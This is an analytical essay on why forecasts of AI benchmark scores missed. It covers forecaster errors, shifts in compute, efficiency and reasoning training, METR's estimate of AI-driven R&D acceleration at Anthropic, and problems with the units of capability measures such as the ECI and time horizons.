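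Forecasters who distrust their sense of difficulty can look at how quickly scores rose on similar benchmarks. Lifland (2022), in *Personal forecasting retrospective*, thinks he gave this history too little weight when he forecast MATH and MMLU. Scores on new language benchmarks had often risen very fast since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came into use. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, in about a year and a half. Lifland also thinks he underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models.

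### Counting in percentage points

Todd blames some of his early misses on how he read small gains. He had not fully appreciated that, if progress is steady in log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise only as a gain of two points will expect a score of 10% to reach just 12% next.

The LEAP panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro look like the same mistake. The best score was 6.7%, and the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. In percentage points, this looks like a gentle slowdown, from a gain of about seven in the first year to just under five in each of the next four. In log-odds, the yearly gain falls by two-thirds, from 0.82 to 0.28. If the experts had kept to their first-year pace in log-odds, they would have forecast about 81% for 2030. Some of them may have had reasons to expect such a sharp slowdown,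 but they were more likely thinking in percentage points.

This error doesn't explain the 2022 miss on MATH. The Hypermind forecasts for MATH rose by 0.67 in log-odds over the first ten months and by about the same amount in each of the next three years, so they nearly followed an S-curve. But they rose too slowly, because the actual rise in those first ten months was 2.6. The error also explains little of Todd's miss on FrontierMath. OpenAI had reported about 24% for o3 eight months before he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and percentage points are a reasonable guide in that part of the curve.

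### Outdated scores and unpublished ones

Part of the Cybench miss may have come from a starting score that was too low. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey's organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median forecast of 62% was a rise of 1.1 in log-odds from 35%. The same rise from 45% gives about 71%, so a correct starting score might have reduced the miss from 20 points to 11. This assumes that respondents extrapolated from the score they were given, but some may have relied on how difficult the benchmark seemed.

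Expecting companies to withhold results was reasonable in principle, since the question concerned published scores. Many respondents thought a high score on a hacking test would bring a company unwelcome scrutiny. At first, the evidence seemed to support them. When AI Digest reviewed the forecasts in spring 2025, nobody had published a Cybench score for o3, although OpenAI had reported that its models' score on a similar internal test had risen from 23% for o1 to 58% for o3. By the end of the year, however, there was a published Cybench score of 82%.

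Epoch AI suspects that the same expectation slightly lowered the forecast for OpenAI's rating of chemical and biological risk, which respondents gave only a 30% chance of rising. But OpenAI would have had a similar motive to play down the other risks, and respondents thought the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings were more likely than not to rise. Their larger error was to expect that models could not give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which would be enough to raise the chemical and biological rating. Many respondents also argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that.

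### Intervals that are too narrow

A forecaster can choose a poor median and still give the actual result a fair probability. Lifland found that he often gave it too little. On Metaculus, his yes-or-no forecasts were well calibrated, but when he forecast a quantity, too many results fell in the most extreme 5% of his distribution. He suggests mixing in a very wide distribution with a small weight, to allow for causes the forecaster has not thought of.

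In the first round of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva had reached 50.3% by the start of that month. Steinhardt allows that they may not have had time to consider the result, and they raised their forecasts in the final round.

Steinhardt and the AI experts in the same tournament gave nearly the same median for MATH in 2024 (80.7% and 80%), but his range was wider. His 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, Metaculus users put the chance of a result above his 95th percentile at 7% and above theirs at about 15%, compared with the 5% that a 95th percentile implies. Steinhardt attributes the difference to practice, because most beginners underestimate how wide such a range has to be.

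Narrow intervals were much less of a problem in the 2025 survey. Across the seven questions for which Epoch AI gives figures, an average of 77% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result. The lowest share was 58%, for the question on company revenue.

### Why SWE-bench Verified fell short

Excessive caution alone doesn't explain the forecast errors, because the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 88%, was 7 points too high. Respondents forecasting this benchmark did many of the things that the Cybench forecasters had neglected. Some pointed out that coding tasks suit reasoning models. Others noted that companies train specifically for this benchmark, which Anthropic often puts first when it announces a model. Still others argued that scores follow an S-curve and usually climb quickly from around 72% towards saturation, which they expected at about 90%.

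Epoch AI considers all of these arguments broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 80.9%. Faulty tasks probably don't explain it, since separate analyses put them at 5% to 10% of the benchmark. But in Epoch AI's own runs of many models, only 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model. The median respondent thus expected a single system to do slightly better than all of those models combined.

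The starting score may have been a larger problem. According to AI Digest, o3's reported 71.7% was its best result from five attempts at each task, but the forecasting question allowed only one attempt. The best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%. Going from 71.7% to 88% is a rise of 1.06 in log-odds, and the same rise from 62% leads to 82.5%, within two points of the result. Respondents who started from o3's score may therefore have judged the pace of improvement about right but applied it to the wrong starting score. Others started from 55%, which was too low, so this can't fully explain the median. Uncertainty about the starting score can push forecasts in either direction, and on Cybench it pushed them down.

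### Evidence that forecasters can do better

If forecasters' reasoning was at fault, taking more care should improve their forecasts. Steinhardt tested this on himself in July 2022, after the first set of misses. He spent an hour with his research group forecasting the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, and published the reasoning along with the numbers.

Scores on MATH had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and the group calculated that continuing at that rate would give 85.1%. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early gain, so Steinhardt guessed that MATH would advance at 60% of its previous rate, which gave 71%. An estimate based on likely technical improvements also gave 71%. He then lowered the forecast to account for the chance that nobody would publish a major advance, raised it because he had underestimated progress before, and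 moved it towards the Metaculus median of 74%. His final median forecasts were 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU.

The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU score of 86.4% was at the 66th. He judged that Metaculus users had done slightly better than he had. Their medians were similar to his, so his result was not just his own luck.

Steinhardt also checked whether his forecast had been right for the reasons he gave. The MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had trained further on mathematics. He estimated that about 8 points of the gain came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, 9 from a larger and better-proportioned model, and 2 from more training data. He had foreseen most of these sources but had forgotten that newer models would also be trained on more data. He had also overlooked that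 a new model could be worse in some respects. This one had been trained on a smaller amount of specialised mathematical text.

Steinhardt himself says that two results are not much evidence of calibration. A forecaster with needlessly wide intervals would also get results near the middle, and his 80% interval for MATH ran from 55% to 90%. The result also depended on the contest's rules, which excluded a method from the same GPT-4 experiment because it had used disallowed training data. That method chose among many attempts and scored about ten points higher, near 80%, which would still have been inside his interval.

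Other researchers improved as well. Steinhardt had believed that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did, but the AI experts in the 2022 tournament forecast MATH and MMLU better than the superforecasters. He suspects that experts who register forecasts are more likely to be right. He also thinks effort made a difference, because his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while participants in the tournament gave formal numbers and earned a little money for accuracy.

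The improvement did not extend to everything. According to a 2023 essay in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, researchers surveyed in mid-2022 thought AI was years away from being able to write an essay for a high-school history class. Models could do so within months.

In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The RE-Bench forecasts give this view some direct support, because respondents who forecast a score between 0.9 and 1.2, near the eventual 1.13, tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. Many of those who forecast less than 0.9 described their answer as little more than a guess.

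Todd thinks he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Little evidence is available yet to check this. The panel's survey on LiveCodeBench Pro, one of his two worst misses, ran until 20 December 2025. The more promising forecast he cites, for METR's 80% time horizon, resolves at the end of this month.

### When extrapolation also missed

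Forecasters who followed a trend often missed anyway. In the 2025 survey, many of those who explained their revenue forecasts extended growth of two to three times a year. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Epoch AI reworked the forecast from a more accurate $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

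Epoch AI's review describes its author's opposite mistake on FrontierMath. The forecast, made in May 2025, was that the best score would be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and the review maintains that even 75% would not have been an unreasonable forecast. Roughly three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, and simulations of benchmark progress from the limited data then available also pointed to a high score. The result was 40.7%. According to the review, the difficulty levels were a poor guide to which problems models could solve, and the forecast gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump. That jump was also smaller than it looked. OpenAI's own test had put o3 at about 25%, but the best score Epoch AI measured for the model was closer to 18.7%.

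Extending the line would have overestimated the 2023 MATH score by more than 15 points, so Steinhardt's success does not show that forecasters should simply follow the trend, either. Extending it in log-odds would have made the error larger, since the pace from March 2021 to June 2022 would have given 88% a year later. His forecast was close because he judged that progress would slow, and he could not have worked out by how much from the trend alone.

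Steinhardt had several trends to choose from for MMLU. Between December 2021 and March 2022, the best score from models without special training on the test rose by 7.5 points. It had risen by 11.1 points over the previous 14 months, and by 16.1 points over the 17 months to December 2021. Continued for a year from 67.5%, these rates give 97.5%, 77% and 79%. The actual score, 86.4%, was roughly in the middle of that range. Steinhardt said it was unclear which period to use and chose a rate between the extremes. In early 2025, Todd faced a similar choice between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and his forecasts often fell halfway between them.

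Extrapolating a trend can also go wrong for mundane reasons. In the Metaculus tournament, Lifland extrapolated the number of new AI papers without allowing for the fact that researchers submit far more papers at some times of year than at others.

A group forecast can be accurate even if its members did not understand the trend. The median FrontierMath forecast in 2025 was right because early respondents guessed too low and later ones too high. AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones, may be another example. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges the researchers' overall expectations "just right", but Planned Obsolescence points out that progress was faster than they expected in language and programming and slower in games and robotics. Much of their apparent accuracy came from averaging these opposite errors.

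### The misses that better reasoning would not have prevented

Better use of public information would have improved Hypermind's MMLU forecast for 2023 and removed some of the errors on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. It would probably have raised the long-range forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro. But even for MMLU, some relevant information was not public. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's article that they did not forecast on the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before its release.

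The first MATH miss is much harder to blame on forecasters. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had tested models of very different sizes and found almost no trend to follow. A version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 6.9% after extra training on mathematics. GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters but without that training, scored 5.2%. They estimated that reaching 40% by increasing size alone would take about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters, more than 10<sup>23</sup> times as many as GPT-3 had. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering, yet step-by-step reasoning was one of the techniques that helped Minerva score 50.3% the following year.

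Forecasters who followed that trend would have predicted almost no progress, so the Hypermind median of 12.7% was already higher than the data implied. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that large gains would probably need new algorithms, and researchers found them sooner than anyone in the contest expected. Lifland's precedents from other benchmarks would have justified a much wider distribution, with a real chance of reaching 50%, but hardly a median near 50% only ten months ahead.

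The famous open problems in mathematics are an even harder case. When AI Impacts asked researchers about them in December 2024, AI had not solved any problem of that stature, so there was no series of dates to extend. Forecasters had to guess how well AI's scores on problems with known answers would predict its ability to do original mathematics. Todd thought the gap between the two might be large, which is one reason he gave only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

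## The view that compute and new training methods changed the trend

According to the second explanation, most of the large misses happened because the causes of progress changed, so even a perfect extrapolation of past scores would have been wrong. For example, better reasoning by forecasters would not have corrected the 2022 forecast for MATH, because researchers reached 50% with methods that the models in the earlier data had not used. A trend in scores lasts only while its causes keep growing at the same rate, and those rates have changed more than once since 2021. Developers bought more computing power and better training data, then taught models to reason at length, and by 2026 were handing part of their research to the models.

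### Two growth rates that multiply

Developers can make a model more capable by training it with more compute or by using the compute better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures the second by how much less training compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. If better methods and cleaner data let a developer match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. The two combine into a single quantity:

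effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

In this framework, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount to a measure such as the ECI. The quantities that make up effective compute are multiplied together, so their yearly growth rates multiply too.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the current growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year, and the efficiency article gives a guess of about tenfold a year for efficiency. If training compute grows as fast as that spending, effective compute grows roughly 40-fold in one year and 64,000-fold in three.

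Both inputs are uncertain. Anthropic's spending also covers inference, and total computing capacity, which Epoch AI tracks through chip sales, grew only 2.6-fold in a year. Suppose the true rates are four and ten, but several forecasters assume other values. The last column of the table shows when AI systems would actually reach the level each forecaster expected after three years.

| Assumed growth in training compute | Assumed growth in efficiency | Effective compute after three years | Actual arrival of that level |
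|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 10× | 64,000× | on time |
| 2.6× | 10× | about 17,600× | 4 months early |
| 4× | 3× | about 1,700× | 1 year early |
| 4× | 2× | 512× | 16 months early |
| 4× | 50× | 8,000,000× | 16 months late |

The forecaster who assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year underestimates it by a factor of 3.3 after one year, 11 after two and 37 after three. Ajeya Cotra may have made a similar error in her well-known "bioanchors" model, which originally gave a median date of around 2050 for human-level AI. Epoch AI repeats the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated the growth in efficiency.

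The assumed values of 2 and 50 in the table are the ends of the author's 80% interval. Published estimates vary even more, with error bars running from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some researchers pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Few models have both a known amount of training compute and a comparable score, so a single pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that gain repeated every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, in a year.

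Other researchers fit a statistical model of compute, capability and time to all the data at once. The article's author had done this in an earlier paper, assuming that every company's methods were equally good at any given moment. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that companies' methods differ in quality, and that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate.

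The author still thinks efficiency grows several-fold a year, because different methods agree on that much and individual comparisons support it. For example, gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU. Comparisons like this imply growth of two to five times a year. But as the table shows, even that range makes a three-year forecast uncertain, because it compounds to a gain of anywhere from 8 to 125 times.

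### From compute to a score

Even a forecaster who knew effective compute exactly would have trouble predicting a benchmark score accurately. During training, developers usually track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss is averaged over many predictions, so it falls smoothly as compute grows. But benchmark tasks are usually marked right or wrong, and one mistake can make a long solution wrong.

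Some problems have ten steps, and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the problem in about 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. A gradual improvement in the underlying skill therefore produces a large rise in the score. Earlier, when the model got half the steps wrong, it solved about one problem in a thousand, so someone watching only the score would have seen almost no improvement.

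Researchers began testing these relationships seriously in 2024. Ho and colleagues cite David Owen's finding from that year that benchmark scores roughly follow an S-curve as compute grows and are especially hard to forecast before the steep part. Also in 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto combined scores into broader measures of capability and related those to compute. Combining benchmarks helps because the peculiarities of any one test partly cancel out. Ho and colleagues found that their combined index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons across models, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

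Compute alone has since become a worse predictor of AI capabilities. Epoch AI observes that models improved in the year before its article even though training compute grew little, so a forecast based only on compute would have predicted a slowdown. Small experiments can also mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many improvements look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A curve fitted to one family of models forecasts larger models of the same kind, but developers keep changing the kind of model they build.

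### Where the efficiency gains come from

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have increased about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this suspicious because the two models' designs are not very different. It suggests two possible sources for the unexplained gain, which have different consequences for forecasters.

Better data is one of the changes in training. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to synthetic text, which other models write for training. They also train small models to imitate larger ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, though this comparison overstates the savings because it leaves out the compute used to train the original. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments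 for reinforcement learning.

The other possibility is that a few old inventions become more valuable as models grow. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments Epoch AI describes, compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older text-processing design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when trained with 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. Extrapolating to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, close to the largest training runs of 2024 by the researchers' measure, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of it came from switching to transformers and better balancing model size against the amount of training data, while the other improvements they tested added little.

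If this is right, the growth rates of compute and efficiency in the decomposition are not independent. Some of the efficiency gains that seem to come from new ideas come from building larger models, so slower growth in training compute would also slow the growth in efficiency. A forecaster who accounted for the compute slowdown but kept efficiency growth at ten would overestimate progress, and would underestimate it if compute grew faster than planned.

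The experiments are weak evidence for that conclusion. The largest used about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so the headline figure extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The researchers took the contribution of better data from earlier studies and left out reasoning training. Their overall rate, 2.23-fold a year, is well below the author's guess of tenfold. And if efficiency gains came mainly from scale, models should not have improved as much as they did in a year when training compute hardly grew; better data explains that improvement more easily.

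### Training on answers a computer can check

The clearest change in training method came in late 2024 with reasoning models, which used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. Until then, language models had learned mostly by predicting text that people had written.

Training starts from a model that can already solve some of the problems. The model attempts each one many times, writing out its reasoning. A program checks each final answer against the known one or, for code, runs a set of tests. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely and the reasoning that led to wrong answers less likely. The improved model tries again, now gets some of the harder problems right, and can learn from those too.

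Nobody has to write example solutions or grade attempts, so a developer can run the training cycle millions of times. Mathematics and programming gained first because a computer can check a number or run a program in moments, whereas a person has to judge a legal argument or a business plan. Many mathematics and programming benchmarks, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, also score answers automatically, so the training closely resembles the test.

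Reasoning training works only when a model can already solve some of the problems it is trained on, which helps to explain why the scores moved so abruptly. A model that solves a problem once in 50 tries will produce about two correct solutions in 100 attempts, and the training can reinforce those. At a rate of once in 10,000, it will usually produce none, so ordinary training has to improve the model first. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would probably have achieved little on a model as small as GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of it then. Scores from earlier, weaker models therefore gave little warning of the change.

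Inference compute adds to the effect. A model that writes out its reasoning can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Training that rewards only correct final answers reinforces good use of the extra length. In the ten-step problem above, a model that learned to correct half its mistakes would go from 80% to 90% reliability on each step, and its success rate would more than triple.

The Epoch AI article estimates that the early gain from reasoning models was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute on benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By the article's guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year, this one change matched a year of ordinary efficiency gains. The timing also roughly fits. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score nearly doubled from April 2024, around the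 time developers turned to reinforcement learning.

### A gain that may not repeat

A sudden improvement in method can raise performance without permanently raising the rate of improvement. In this case, that is mostly because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds more compute than the last. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on ordinary training and one unit on reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold adds only nine units. Another tenfold increase adds 90 and nearly doubles the total. A third adds 900, making the total more than five times what it was after the second.

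Developers could scale up reinforcement learning tenfold twice because it started as such a small share of their total budget. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. Models keep their gains, but progress slows towards its earlier pace unless something else speeds it up. A forecaster who extrapolates from the period of fast growth will then predict too much progress.

Ryan Greenblatt tried to apply this kind of reasoning in advance. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he writes that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and got much larger training runs to work. His test for such progress was that, by about the time GPT-5 came out, models would have a 50% time horizon of eight hours, nearly saturate SWE-bench Verified, and score perhaps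 75% to 80% on Cybench.

The large jump did not come. Time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but they doubled in about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 in 2025, so progress was perhaps 50% faster than usual. Greenblatt noted that the data would also fit a single bump at the release of o3, followed by a return to roughly the old pace. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and expected doubling times of around 170 days for the next two years.

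He was right about the cause but misjudged the size of its effect. Even the size looked different a few months later on one of his measures, Cybench, where the best published score was 82% by the end of the year. His test was also tied to a date, and outsiders find it hard to estimate how long it takes to scale up a new kind of training.

Developers may also be able to postpone the return to the old pace by spending more. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. The companies can spend much of that revenue on compute. But total growth has accelerated mostly because Anthropic's share of the revenue has risen. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so a larger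 share for Anthropic raises the total growth rate even if neither company grows faster than before.

Inference has more room to grow than spending on chips alone suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same chips are quickly becoming better at inference, which is a reason to doubt that gains from it will run out soon. Users still pay for long reasoning every time they run a model, which should limit how much of it they buy.

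### AI's contribution to AI research

If models speed up the work of the people who build them, the pace of the causes of progress will change again, and this time the change may not fade. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing.

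METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

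*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR is less sure of its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Most of the tasks behind the index also have clear answers.

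Doubling overall progress would require a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the same decomposition. Let c be the yearly growth in the logarithm of training compute and s the yearly growth in the logarithm of efficiency. If c stays the same while the sum c + s doubles, s has to rise to c + 2s, which is 2 + c/s times its old value. This factor is 3 if compute and efficiency previously contributed equally, and 2.5 if efficiency contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 to account for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

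Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra reckons that if labour and experiments matter equally, effective labour has to increase by roughly the square of the increase in efficiency growth, or four to nine times. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about twelve times.

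The agreement between ten and twelve offers limited reassurance, because ten depends on a chain of assumptions and twelve on people's impressions of their own productivity. Under the decomposition, if training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, doubling the pace of progress means that efficiency growth rises from tenfold to 400-fold a year, or from threefold to 36-fold. Readers who find these rates hard to believe have some reason to doubt that the index measures progress on a constant scale.

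More direct measures of researchers' work show large changes, but the effect of these changes on progress is unclear. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

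OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents at the company were doing 3.1 standard workdays of work for every human workday. Researchers were each running more experiments, though they also had considerably more compute. Agents did very little high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than these measures because the work that agents do badly becomes the bottleneck.

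### Other readings of Anthropic's acceleration

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the change of pace in 2024 occurred in OpenAI's models, not Anthropic's. Anthropic's models had a break of about the same size in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 break, because agents were not yet good enough, so the 2025 break may simply be Anthropic getting the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later.

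On this reading, each company sped up once, and the industry's best score rose steeply twice because a different company led each time. Anthropic's acceleration would then be another one-off gain. This reading fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025, but it conflicts with METR's judgement that AI is mainly responsible now. The evidence for that judgement is among the material that Anthropic removed.

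A single strong model might also account for part of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the jump could be temporary if Anthropic trained Mythos with an unusually large amount of compute. The article's rough guess of 10<sup>27</sup> training operations is about what the longer industry trend would predict, though it may still be high for Anthropic.

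By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

Google's finding and METR's estimate concern different companies, so both could be correct. But Google's finding suggests that a company can automate parts of its research without speeding up the research overall.

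The speed-up at Anthropic is probably real, and AI probably contributes to it, but the size of that contribution is much less certain than the headline figure. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would quickly cancel out any gain in labour, but still thinks the shortage could take effect later, particularly if the best new methods work only at larger scales. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

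None of this can explain the earlier forecast errors, because agents were of little use to researchers in 2022, when scores on MATH and MMLU exceeded the forecasts. METR gives them the smaller role even in late 2025. Agents matter more for forecasts that resolve from 2026 onwards, such as the LEAP panel's.

### Causes that are clearer afterwards

One objection to this explanation is that it can be made to fit any result after the fact. Its proponents can credit a new method when scores beat the forecast and blame diminishing returns to the last one when scores fall short. This makes the explanation of little help to forecasters, who have to commit to a number in advance.

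The record partly supports this objection. AI Digest survey respondents who answered after OpenAI announced o3 knew that reasoning models had arrived and were unusually good at mathematics, but their median forecast for FrontierMath was still too high. The survey's median for SWE-bench Verified was also too high, although some respondents had correctly pointed out that reasoning models suit coding. Greenblatt understood the mechanism better than most forecasters but expected it to take effect sooner than it did.

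The causes also differ between misses. Reasoning models can't explain the 2022 MATH result, which came two years before them. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that large gains on MATH would need new methods, but forecasters could not get a date or a score from that. They could not have got either from the decomposition, because published estimates of efficiency growth differ too widely.

The causes were hard to quantify but still useful beforehand. Reinforcement learning needs checkable answers, which was a reason to expect faster gains on mathematics and code than elsewhere. It also started from a tiny share of the budget, so there was reason to expect the gains to come quickly and later slow down. Neither fact lets a forecaster set a median accurate to within ten points, but they are grounds for putting real probability on a break in the trend, which the Hypermind forecasters of 2021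 hardly did.

The two explanations are therefore more similar than they first appear. A change in the causes of progress can justify a median that turned out too low, but it does little to justify a narrow interval. Researchers had changed how they trained language models several times before 2021, so a forecaster could have expected another change without knowing what it would be.

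## The view that the measurements distort the pace

Some of the forecast error may come from the tests themselves, which both explanations so far assume are accurate. If a benchmark marked correct answers as wrong when people made their forecasts, and its designers fixed it before the outcome was measured, part of the gap between forecast and outcome comes from the fix rather than from AI progress. A more basic worry is that nobody can say how large a miss was without a reliable unit to measure it in.

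### Scales without equal units

Gregory Lewis, a contractor with the research group Forethought, argued in August 2026 that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius. One degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is warming faster than it was an hour ago. Nobody has shown that a point on a benchmark, or a unit of any other AI measure, is the same gain in capability everywhere on its scale. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but few people would call that pupil 50% better.

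Epoch AI's capability index puts all models on one scale by assuming that benchmark scores follow a logistic S-curve. Lewis objects that the index's units come from this assumed curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two, only because the curve is logistic. Curves with thinner tails or a lopsided shape can fit the scores about as well but give different intervals. The method also assumes that the curves for all benchmarks differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores establish only the order of the models.

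Psychologists have the same problem with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by convention. But they have more data, since a test of human ability may contain hundreds of questions that thousands of people have answered. By Lewis's count, the ECI covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and the typical model has scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

The tests also change along with the models. If progress slows but designers start writing benchmarks on which small gains in capability produce large gains in score, the index could keep rising in a straight line. The fitting procedure can in principle separate the two effects, but only by relying on the assumed curve.

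Time horizons may also distort the pace of progress, even though they look safer because a minute is a real unit. Lewis compares two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all earlier progress in AI.

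Lewis also finds that the horizon doubles for roughly every six-point rise in the raw share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Steady growth in that share and exponential growth in the horizon therefore describe the same results. He suspects that the horizon grows exponentially because each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs.

The time horizon depends heavily on whose completion times are used. METR's engineers did some tasks from METR's codebase about ten times as fast as the people METR had hired to be timed, presumably in part because the engineers knew the code. Using the engineers' times would reduce the measured length of those tasks by more than three doublings.

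The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on one class of easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. The earlier expectation was about four times. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a factor of 20 is about two and a half years of progress.

The curve fit can also lower a model's estimated horizon when the model does better. Opus 4.6 failed some of the shortest tasks, and changing those failures to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. This happens because METR fits one slope to short and long tasks together. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

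### What a change of scale leaves intact

Much of the forecasting record still holds if this argument is right. Lewis accepts that the model with the higher score is probably the better one. He finds a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI scores and the models' simple rank order, and expects another reasonable curve to give much the same broad picture. He also thinks people can roughly compare gaps without a proper scale. For example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, but the gap between the United States and North Korea is plainly much larger.

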